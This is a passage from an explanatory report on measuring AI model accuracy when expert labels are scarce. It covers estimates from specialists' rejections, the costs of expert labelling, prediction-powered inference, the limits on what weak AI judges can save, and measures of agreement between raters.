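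The clinic then counts how often the adviser avoided the rejected option. Let $K$ be the number of options, $A$ the adviser's accuracy and $q$ the share of rejected options it avoided. When the adviser is right, it always avoids the rejected option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of $K-1$ wrong options, and the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them. It therefore picks the rejected option with probability $1/(K-1)$. Over all the rejections,

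$$q = 1 - \frac{1-A}{K-1}.$$

Solving for accuracy gives

$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

With $K=4$ and $q=0.9$, the estimated accuracy is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$, or 70%. The adviser picked the rejected option in 10% of cases, but a random rejection reveals only a third of errors on average, so the estimated error rate is 30%. An adviser that guesses avoids the rejected option 75% of the time, which the formula correctly converts to 25% accuracy. Reporting the raw 75% or 90% as accuracy would be badly misleading.

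### How many rejections equal a full label

Multiplying by $K-1$ also multiplies the random error. The variance of an average of $n_c$ rejections is $q(1-q)/n_c$, so the variance of the accuracy estimate is

$$\frac{(K-1)^2 q(1-q)}{n_c} = \frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n_c}.$$

With $n_o$ full labels, the variance is $A(1-A)/n_o$. Setting the two equal shows how many rejections give the same precision:

$$n_c = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n_o.$$

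One full label is worth about 3.9 rejections when there are four options and the model is 70% accurate, and 71 rejections when there are sixteen options and the model is 20% accurate. The method therefore suits short lists of options and models that are usually right.

The clinic can use its confirmations as well as its rejections. Yin and colleagues average the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At 70% accuracy, 100 confirmations give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and 300 rejections give 5.2. The confirmations therefore get 56% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points. The clinic would need about 178 fully labelled cases to match the precision it gets from 400 yes-or-no questions, and no one there could have made those complete diagnoses.

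In practice, the clinic must estimate the weights from its data. Using the same cases for this introduces a small bias, which the clinic can avoid by setting some cases aside. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. It came out almost the same in their experiments.

### Tests in finance, medicine and agent design

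Yin and colleagues tested the formulas on ordinary benchmarks. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano at 78.3% from 300 full labels and 77.0% from 300 rejections. Its accuracy over all the questions was 78.0%. The estimates from rejections were close on average but varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across three runs, compared with 1.7 for full labels.

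They then chose two tasks that resemble divided expertise. The first assigns Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, as if a separate analyst covered each industry. The second assigns abstracts of medical papers to disease categories. The table gives the estimated accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run.

| Estimated accuracy (%) | Full labels only | Rejections only | Combined |
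|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

The medical result is good, but the smaller finance test had many options and a weak model. Randomly routing 496 reports among 16 analysts yields about 31 confirmations and 465 rejections. By the formula above, those rejections are worth six or seven full labels, so they barely improved the estimate.

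Rejections can also guide the design of AI systems. ADAS and AFlow use a language model to propose *workflows* (sequences of prompts and model calls) and keep those that score well on a validation set. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on rejections. They report that the resulting workflows beat seven hand-designed ones on GPQA, multiple-choice mathematics and the medical abstracts.

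They tried both the raw share $q$ and the accuracy estimate derived from it, and reported whichever did better.

| Test accuracy (%) | ADAS, raw share | ADAS, converted | AFlow, raw share | AFlow, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the larger variance of the converted score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the conversion stretches real differences as much as noise and never changes which of two workflows scores higher on the same questions. The search programs may be sensitive to the size of the scores, or the differences may be luck. Luck is likely to matter on GPQA, where the validation set had only 88 questions. The estimated accuracy of a workflow that is 47% accurate would have a standard error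 of about 12 points. Choosing the better of two variants for each benchmark also slightly favours the new method.

A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answers they already had, so their simulated specialists never made a mistake. The results confirm the mathematics and show how noisy the estimates are, but not how well real cardiologists or analysts would do.

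### When a specialist rejects the right answer

Suppose that 5% of the rejected options were in fact right, and that the specialists' mistakes have nothing to do with the adviser's. The adviser is still right 70% of the time. On the 95% of rejections that are sound, it avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, as before. On the other 5%, it avoids the option only when it is itself wrong, which is 30% of the time. The clinic therefore observes

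$$q = 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.87,$$

and the formula gives $3 \times 0.87 - 2 = 0.61$. A 5% error rate among the rejections has lowered the estimate from 70% to 61%.

In general, if a share $r$ of the rejected options are right, the estimate is on average

$$\hat{A} = A - r(KA - 1).$$

The better the adviser, the further its apparent accuracy falls below its true accuracy. With four options and $r = 0.05$, a perfect adviser would appear right only 85% of the time. A ten-point lead between two advisers would shrink to eight points, whereas a 5% error rate in a four-option answer key would shrink it only to 9.3.

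Specialists don't have to be very poor to produce this result. Of the clinic's 400 cases, about 100 reach the specialist whose option is right. If she misses 16 of them, about 5% of the clinic's 316 rejections are false. Experts in GPQA's fields disagreed with the question writers more than 16% of the time, although answering a four-option question isn't the same as confirming or rejecting a single diagnosis.

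The error can also make the adviser look better than it is. Some cases may be so unusual that both the specialist and the adviser get them wrong. If all the false rejections fall on cases the adviser gets wrong, the adviser avoids the rejected option every time and gets credit for it, which raises the estimate to 75%.

The best evidence on real rejections comes from people with no special training. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowd workers a picture with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to select one that was wrong. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the rejected labels were right, depending on the set of pictures. On the best-known set, CIFAR-10, the error rate was 3.9%, compared with 10% for choosing at random. Rejecting a label was therefore easy, but the workers improved on chance less than people do when they name the right label.

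Wang and colleagues used these labels to train image classifiers, and one standard method's accuracy fell from 64% with simulated rejections to 35% with real ones. They found that false rejections did more damage than any other departure from the usual assumptions. Training a classifier differs from estimating accuracy, and specialists may be more careful than workers who earned three cents for ten images. Still, the drop is a reason for caution about results from simulated specialists.

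The clinic could measure its own specialists by slipping in cases whose diagnosis it already knows. If it finds that a share $r$ of rejections are false, it can correct the estimate:

$$A = \frac{\hat{A} - r}{1 - rK}.$$

With $\hat{A} = 0.61$ and $r = 0.05$, the correction gives 70%. It works only if the known cases are as hard as the others. The clinic turned to partial judgements because nobody could settle the hard cases, so the known ones are probably easier.

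Specialists can also make the opposite mistake and confirm a wrong option. Hashem and colleagues observed specialists pulling cases towards their own specialty, which would produce such false confirmations. These matter a great deal because most specialists are asked about an option that is wrong. Suppose the specialists confirm all 100 right options but also 10% of the 300 wrong ones. The clinic then has 130 confirmations, of which 30, or 23%, are false. An adviser that is right 70% of the time would match only about 56% of these supposed full labels. The estimate from the rejections would still be 70%, so a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the specialists are making mistakes. With 400 cases, though, a gap of ten points could easily be chance.

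### Why the specialist must be chosen at random

An evaluator who sent each case to the specialist most likely to help, as a doctor would, would ruin the accuracy estimate. Suppose each case goes to the specialist for the most tempting wrong option, and the adviser chooses that option in 60% of its errors instead of a third. An adviser that is right 70% of the time then avoids the rejected option in only 82% of cases, and the formula gives an accuracy of 46%. If each case instead goes to the specialist for an option so absurd that the adviser never picks it, the estimated accuracy is 100%.

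Letting people choose what to reject causes similar trouble. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who knows monkeys better than other animals and so tends to answer "not a monkey". Wang and colleagues' workers favoured rejecting "airplane" and "automobile" when the picture showed an animal. Yu and colleagues show how to correct for such habits in training when the probability of each rejection, given the true answer, is known. Estimating those probabilities usually requires some true answers.

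Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the option at random and asking a yes-or-no question about it. This wastes some of the specialists' time, because a neurologist has to consider many cases that obviously aren't neurological. She also has to answer every time. If she declines the difficult cases, the remaining rejections no longer come from a random sample, and the estimate reflects the adviser's accuracy on easier cases.

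### Answers that combine fields

The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right and that it belongs to one field. This assumption fails for many of Hausmann and colleagues' patients, for whom the right answer is "A and C" rather than A, B or C alone. Suppose a patient has a heart disease and a hormone disorder, and the adviser names only the heart disease. The adviser passes if the clinic asks the gastroenterologist or the neurologist, who rejects the option from her own field, or the cardiologist, who confirms hers. Only the endocrinologist's answer reveals the mistake. The method would therefore usually miss the error that the Swiss physicians made most often.

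The clinic could list every combination as a separate option. Four fields give 15 combinations of one or more, and a cardiologist who says "not the heart" rules out eight of them. The simple formula no longer applies, but Yin and colleagues note that researchers have studied labels that reject several options together.

Alternatively, each specialist could judge her own part of the adviser's answer. This would measure the accuracy of each part but not of the whole. If the adviser is right about each of the four fields in 90% of cases, it could be right about all four in anywhere from 60% to 90% of cases, or 66% if its errors are independent. To find the true figure, all four specialists would have to judge answers about the same patients, which takes four reviews per case instead of one. They could still miss an error that falls outside all their fields. Scott and Campbell point out that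 some symptoms come from interactions between two diseases or between a disease and a drug, and that generalists seem to handle these better than specialists do.

### Work that has no list of options

Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into multiple-choice ones. When a large software system fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the bug is in theirs. This works because the components form a complete list and the bug is usually in one of them. A research report or a treatment plan has no such list. A specialist can still reject a claim in it, but without a value for $K$ we can't calculate how many undetected errors each rejection represents.

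People who evaluate such work often judge the parts that don't require knowledge of the field. For *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), three AI researchers graded machine-written literature surveys, including nine sets on topics outside computer science. They assessed organisation, use of the literature and quality of writing, but were not asked to verify every technical claim. Their grades are therefore evidence of those qualities, but little evidence of whether the surveys were correct.

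Studies of peer review describe a similar difficulty. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) reviews evidence that reviewers judge work spanning several fields by the standards of their own field. Qualitative studies suggested that such work suffers as a result, but quantitative studies had not firmly confirmed this at the time.

Ratings of AI work that crosses fields also depend on who gives them. In *CrossTrace* (2026), the author rated scientific hypotheses written by a model and gave those that crossed fields the lowest average, 2.50 out of 5. Three specialists, one each from clinical medicine, AI and computational biology, gave such hypotheses 3.67, slightly more than the 3.53 they gave to hypotheses about AI. The samples were tiny (six and five cross-field hypotheses) and may have differed in quality. But specialists may also be lenient about the half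 of a hypothesis they can't follow.

When specialists reject open-ended reports, their rejections can at least set a lower limit on the number of flawed reports. If they find a real mistake in 20 of 100 reports, at least 20 are wrong. The other 80 may contain errors that lie between the specialists' fields.

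## What expert data costs and how far a few labels stretch

Having several specialists judge every answer is expensive, so the clinic has to decide how many judgements it can afford. The cost of a usable label depends on the specialists' hourly pay, how long each judgement takes, how many people have to make it, and how many labels turn out to be faulty. Hourly pay is the easiest of these to find, but on its own it is a poor guide to the cost.

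### Pay by the hour

Several companies now recruit professionals to write and grade questions for AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Some contractors also write the scoring guides that developers use to train and grade models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

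Most adverts offer less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of public adverts, listed these median hourly rates in early December 2026:

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Pay differs this much between platforms partly because they hire in different countries. For roles open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90 an hour in mathematics and science, and the same for testing models for unsafe behaviour.

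Contractors' earnings depend on how much work they get as well as on the advertised rate. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts, and argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has an interest in the claim because Mercor sells that knowledge. It is still plausible, because fewer people know enough to find a model's remaining mistakes once it handles ordinary questions well.

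### The price of a label that can be used

Let $w$ be the hourly rate, $h$ the hours one judgement takes, $r$ the number of people who judge each item and $u$ the share of items that turn out to be sound. If the evaluator throws the faulty items away, each usable label costs

$$\frac{w \times h \times r}{u}.$$

An easy item might take one person five minutes at $30 an hour. If 95% of items are usable, each usable label costs $2.63. A research-level physics problem might take three people three hours each at $170 an hour. If 60% of those are usable, each usable label costs $2,550, almost a thousand times as much, although the hourly rate is less than six times as high.

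In GPQA's validation, three outsiders each spent 35 minutes on a question. At $90 an hour, their time would cost about $158 per question, not including pay for the writer or the two experts.

The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000, or $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. This is cheap for graduate-level work because the writers of most questions received only co-authorship, and it leaves out the organisers' and reviewers' time. Reviewers also read more than 10,000 questions that were later dropped, so Phan and colleagues needed between 5 and 16 first-round reviews for every question they kept. Only 668 questions later passed Zhai and colleagues' audit unchanged, and the prize money comes to about $750 for each of those.

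The total cost of FrontierMath is not public, but some of the payments are. *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an advert reproduced by Effective Altruism New Zealand, offered full-time contributors $2,000 a month plus a bonus for each question, starting at $300 for the easiest. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, and at that rate a $300 bonus works out to about $517 per sound problem. Repairing a flawed problem may be cheaper than replacing it, but someone must first find the error, and the problem may take days to solve. For a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians.

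High costs also affect who controls the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI held back so it could test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

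An answer key can be reused for each new model, but expert grades of open-ended work apply only to the answers the experts read. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by experts, warns that adding newer models becomes steadily less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original graders. New graders would give different scores, so a fair comparison might require repeating the whole study.

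For the clinic, suppose a doctor paid $180 an hour takes ten minutes to grade an answer, so each grade costs $30. Having three doctors grade both advisers on 300 cases would cost $54,000, and grading an updated version of one adviser would cost another $27,000.

### Correcting cheap grades with expensive ones

Machine grades cost far less. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained models to act as judges, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 grades from GPT-4, or four cents each. At that price, the clinic could buy 750 machine grades for the cost of one grade from a doctor. But a machine grader may be too lenient or too harsh, and buying more of its grades won't correct this.

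Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to use a small number of trusted labels to correct a large number of cheap ones. The clinic has an AI grade the adviser's answers to $N$ cases. It then draws another $n$ cases at random from the same population and has both the AI and a doctor grade them. With $f$ for the AI's grade and $y$ for the doctor's, the estimate is

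$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the average machine grade on the large set, and the second is the average gap between the doctor's and the machine's grades on the small one. If the machine grades ten points too high on average, the second term removes those ten points.

Suppose the AI passes 80% of the adviser's answers on 10,000 cases. On another 200, the grades are as follows:

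| | Doctor passes | Doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 130 | 26 |
| AI fails | 6 | 38 |

The doctors pass 136 of the 200 answers (68%), and the AI passes 156 (78%). The AI's pass rate is 10 points higher, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 10 = 70%.

The 95% confidence interval depends on how much the gap varies from case to case:

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

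Here $\sigma^2_{y-f}$, the variance of the gap, is 0.15, and $\sigma^2_f$, the variance of the machine grades, is 0.16. The interval is 70% plus or minus 5.4 points. The doctors' 200 grades alone would give 68% plus or minus 6.5. The machine grades alone would give 80% plus or minus 0.8, a much narrower interval but about ten points too high.

Without the AI, the clinic would need about 284 grades from doctors to get an interval as narrow as 5.4 points. The method therefore saves 84 of those grades, worth $2,520, but needs 10,200 machine grades, which would cost $408 at the 2023 price.

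The estimate is also the doctors' 68% plus the difference between the AI's pass rates on the large set and the small one, 80% − 78%. The gain comes from this second term. The AI's lower pass rate on the small set suggests that those 200 cases happened to be slightly harder than usual, so the method raises the doctors' result by two points. The AI's overall leniency cancels out because it affects both sets equally.

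The clinic can get a more precise estimate by adding only part of that two-point difference, since the AI is an imperfect guide to how hard the cases are. The best share here is about 0.68, which gives 69.4% plus or minus 5.1 points, as precise as about 320 doctors' grades alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced this version because the plain method can give wider intervals than the expert labels alone when the AI's predictions are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic evaluation, notes that any fixed share leaves the estimate unbiased. It also notes that a well-chosen share never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone, since a share of zero uses only those labels.

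The method makes no assumption about how good the AI grader is, but it does depend on how the labelled sample is collected and used. If the clinic tuned the grader on the same 200 cases it uses for the correction, the gap would look smaller and steadier than it is. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that reusing data in this way produced intervals that were too narrow in a test on house prices. They also found that every method gave biased results when a label's chance of being missing depended on its value. This would happen if doctors tended to skip answers they would have failed, which would make the doctors' average too high even without the AI.

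### Why a weak judge can reverse a ranking

Most developers want to compare models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a biased grader may not treat every model alike, so skipping the correction may distort the comparison.

Suppose we score two advisers on 100 yes-or-no questions, using a judge model's answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions. Both advisers are right on those 80, and the first is right on 5 more and the second on 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the key marks correct answers wrong and mistakes right, so the first adviser scores 95 and the second 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that scoring against the judge always reverses the ranking completely on two-option questions when every model being scored is right wherever the judge is right.

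Real models don't improve so neatly, but the problem remains. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to judge the ten leading models on that benchmark in July 2024, the ranking changed substantially. Even a judge that agrees with experts on 85% of cases could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions, only a true lead of more than 30 points is certain to be preserved in its ranking. The clinic must therefore measure the gap between the doctors' grades and the machine's separately for each adviser, which means paying doctors to grade both advisers.

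### The limit of two

How much a machine judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its grades and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues define the *sample efficiency factor* $\tau$ as the number by which a method multiplies the effective number of expert labels. For pass-or-fail grades, they prove that no unbiased method working from such samples can exceed

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

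however many machine grades it uses. Prediction-powered inference with the best share reaches this limit as the number of machine grades grows. In the clinic's example $\rho^2$ is about 0.38, so the limit is 1.62. Buying ten million machine grades instead of ten thousand would raise the value of the doctors' 200 grades from about 320 to 324.

Their main result concerns a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are right and $g$ the share of cases in which the judge's grade matches the truth. If

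$$0.5 \leq g \leq b,$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and $\tau$ is at most 2. The judge can at best halve the number of expert labels.

For example, if an adviser fails 10 of 100 cases and the judge also makes 10 mistakes, the most useful such judge catches all 10 failures and raises 10 false alarms, so only half of the answers it flags are wrong. This gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and $\tau = 1.8$. A judge that instead misses five failures and raises five false alarms has a $\tau$ of about 1.25. Both judges are right 90% of the time, but each makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find.

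This matters for safety testing, where failures may be rare. If an adviser behaves safely in 99% of cases, a judge has to be right in more than 99% of cases before it could reduce the expert labelling needed by more than half. A judge that always answered "safe" would be right in 99% of cases but would miss every failure.

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on real models. On MMLU, $\tau$ stayed below 2 unless one of the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, $\tau$ came close to 2 for some models with GPT-4 as the judge but never reached it. The models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

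### Ways past the limit

The proof assumes that experts grade a random sample, that each grade is a pass or a fail, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the two sets of grades. Changing some of these assumptions helps a little. Having the judge report a probability instead of a verdict raised $\tau$ in the MMLU experiments. But Dorner and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference still cannot raise $\tau$ above 2 if the judge, once its probabilities are calibrated, is no better than the model. Dividing the cases into groups and correcting each group separately also rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier, compared with grouping the expert labels in the same way.

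If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each expert label worth up to twenty. Such a judge is realistic when checking is much easier than doing, when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when the models being graded are cheap ones well behind the frontier. But checking is often hard too on the tasks that most need expert graders.

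Another approach is to bring in outside knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. A simple version uses the earlier formula for approval, $as + (1-a)f$, where $a$ is accuracy and raters approve a share $s$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones. Solving it for accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{\text{approval} - f}{s - f}.$$

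If the clinic knows that its AI grader passes 94% to 97% of right answers and 35% to 45% of wrong ones, it can infer from an 80% pass rate that 67% to 76% of the answers are right, with no new grades from doctors. But it must have measured the grader's error rates on an earlier adviser. If the new adviser makes more persuasive mistakes, the grader will pass more of them, and the true accuracy may be below that range.

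### Errors in the expert labels

Every correction in this section assumes the experts' grades are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their gold-standard data as "trusted but scarce", and their guarantee holds only if that trust is justified. If the clinic's doctors pass too many answers, so that their pass rate is five points too high, the method's estimate will also settle five points too high, and additional grades will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

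*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the experts' own preferences affect whether removing an AI judge's bias helps. It tested a correction for judges that favour long answers, as they often do. The correction helped on a dataset where length had nothing to do with quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, it made the judge worse at finding the summaries that people had rated highest, because people had also given longer summaries higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the longer summaries were better or the people shared the judge's bias.

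The clinic could use the money it saves to improve the labels, for instance by giving each doctor more time or asking specialists to recheck disputed cases. This may reduce label error, but prediction-powered inference cannot measure how much remains.

Prediction-powered inference can even make an accurate AI grader's scores worse. In the clinic's first test, adviser A scored 100 against the doctors' key and adviser B scored 86, but a grader that was never wrong would have given them their true scores, 85 and 95. Prediction-powered inference would treat the differences as the grader's bias, add 15 points to A's score, subtract 9 from B's, and rank the worse adviser first.

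## What agreement between raters shows about their accuracy

A clinic with no answer key for checking its doctors can still observe how often they agree. It can infer little about two doctors' accuracy from their agreement, but with three doctors whose errors are independent, it can calculate their accuracy from how often they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two doctors each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

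| | Second doctor passes | Second doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor passes | 70 | 10 |
| First doctor fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each doctor passes 80% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they graded without reading. Both would pass 64% of answers by chance and both would fail 4%, which makes 68%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill. With $A$ for the observed agreement and $C$ for the agreement expected by chance,

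$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each doctor had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. The HealthBench physicians' agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), two raters who answer every yes-or-no question wrongly always agree, which gives them a kappa of 1. A low kappa is just as hard to interpret. Two doctors who grade answers as pass or fail, and are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, agree on 82% of answers. With the same accuracy, their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers should pass but 0.25 if 95% should.

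Percentage agreement and kappa therefore measure reliability, not validity. Disagreement is more informative, because when two doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of questions, their average accuracy is at most 90%, and the table doesn't rule out a much lower figure.

### Judges built to match a panel

Researchers test many automated judges by how well they agree with experts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built judges to assess how AI models report the news. They interviewed senior experts about how they evaluate AI answers about the news, and turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts independently labelled answers using the standards, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced these labels, then tested it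 on labels they had held back.

They measured agreement between the two experts with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled labels. They used F1 to score the AI judge against the settled labels.

| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
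| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so a higher number on the right doesn't mean the judge outperformed the experts. The team wanted an alpha of at least 0.67, but the experts fell below that on political lean.

These results suggest that the judge can apply the panel's standards to far more answers than the panel could read. They don't show that the standards are good, because a judge also scores higher when it copies the panel's mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth", and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

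The same caution applies to their comparison with judges built without expert help. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ratings of source quality. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code and 0.30 for Codex. But the panel counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its main area of competence, and the agents had no expert labels to learn this from. Their low scores show that their ratings did not match the panel's definition, but not that they were worse at finding unreliable sources.

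Goldfarb and colleagues defend their reliance on experts by citing Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, which include practice with feedback. Someone who judges whether a political answer is neutral seldom gets such feedback. For state control, researchers could at least test the validity of the labels against outside evidence, such as who owns an outlet and who appoints its editors.

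### Telling cases apart and treating them alike

The clinic can also compare a doctor with herself. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and James Shanteau argue that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond consistently to similar ones. They divide the first by the second:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

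CWS stands for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. For numerical grades, discrimination is the *mean square* between cases, which measures how much a rater's average grade varies from case to case. Inconsistency is the mean square within cases, which measures how much her grades for the same case vary. Suppose two doctors each grade three answers twice on a ten-point scale.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
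|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Second doctor | 3, 7 | 6, 4 | 6, 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The first doctor gives nearly the same grade when she grades an answer again, and clearly different grades to different answers. The second doctor's grades for the same answer vary about as much as her grades for different answers, as they might if she graded at random.

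The index doesn't measure whether the first doctor is right. If answer 1 is the best and answer 3 the worst, she has ranked them backwards and still scores 36. A doctor who grades by length would also score well, because an answer's length doesn't change between readings. So would an astrologer who applied the same rules to every birth chart. A program that always gives the same output for the same input has an inconsistency of zero, so its index is infinite if it gives any two answers different grades.

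*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances. The correlation between participants' rankings by the index and by actual accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The researchers computed the golf index from how far each ball rolled, without using the target's position, so a golfer who hit every ball 20 centimetres too far would have kept the same index.

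Closeness to the group's average answer was a better guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. This worked because the participants were reasonably good at the tasks, so their individual errors largely cancelled out. Weiss and colleagues warn that people may also agree on poor answers. They regard a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, so the clinic could use the index to exclude erratic graders but not to certify the rest.

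### Working out accuracy from three raters

Suppose three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If their errors are independent, raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Now rescale agreement so that 0 means a coin toss and 1 means perfect agreement, by setting $c_{12} = 2A_{12} - 1$. Substituting the first equation and factoring gives

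$$c_{12} = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Each bracket is one rater's accuracy on the same scale, with 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels raters 2 and 3, which leaves

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose the correct answers are unknown, but raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.32$ and $c_{23} = 0.24$. The formula gives $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, whose square root is 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

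If the truth is the only thing that makes the raters agree more than chance, we can judge their accuracy from how often they agree. Rater 1 agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other, so under this assumption rater 1 must be the closest to the truth.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this *triplet method* to combine cheap, unreliable sources of training labels. For instance, an analyst could find television interviews with Bernie Sanders by combining face recognition with a search for his name in the captions. Face recognition might fail in poor lighting, and the caption search might fail when his name is misspelled, so their errors are plausibly nearly independent.

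Even with independent errors, the formula gives only the square of each rescaled accuracy, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the example as well as 90%, 80% and 70%. The clinic must therefore assume that its raters are better than guessing. The estimates are also sensitive to chance. If raters 2 and 3 agreed on 60% of the questions instead of 62%, the estimate for rater 1 would rise from 90% to 94%. That two-point difference is smaller than the standard error of their agreement rate on a 300-question test, which is nearly three points.

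### Dawid and Skene's model

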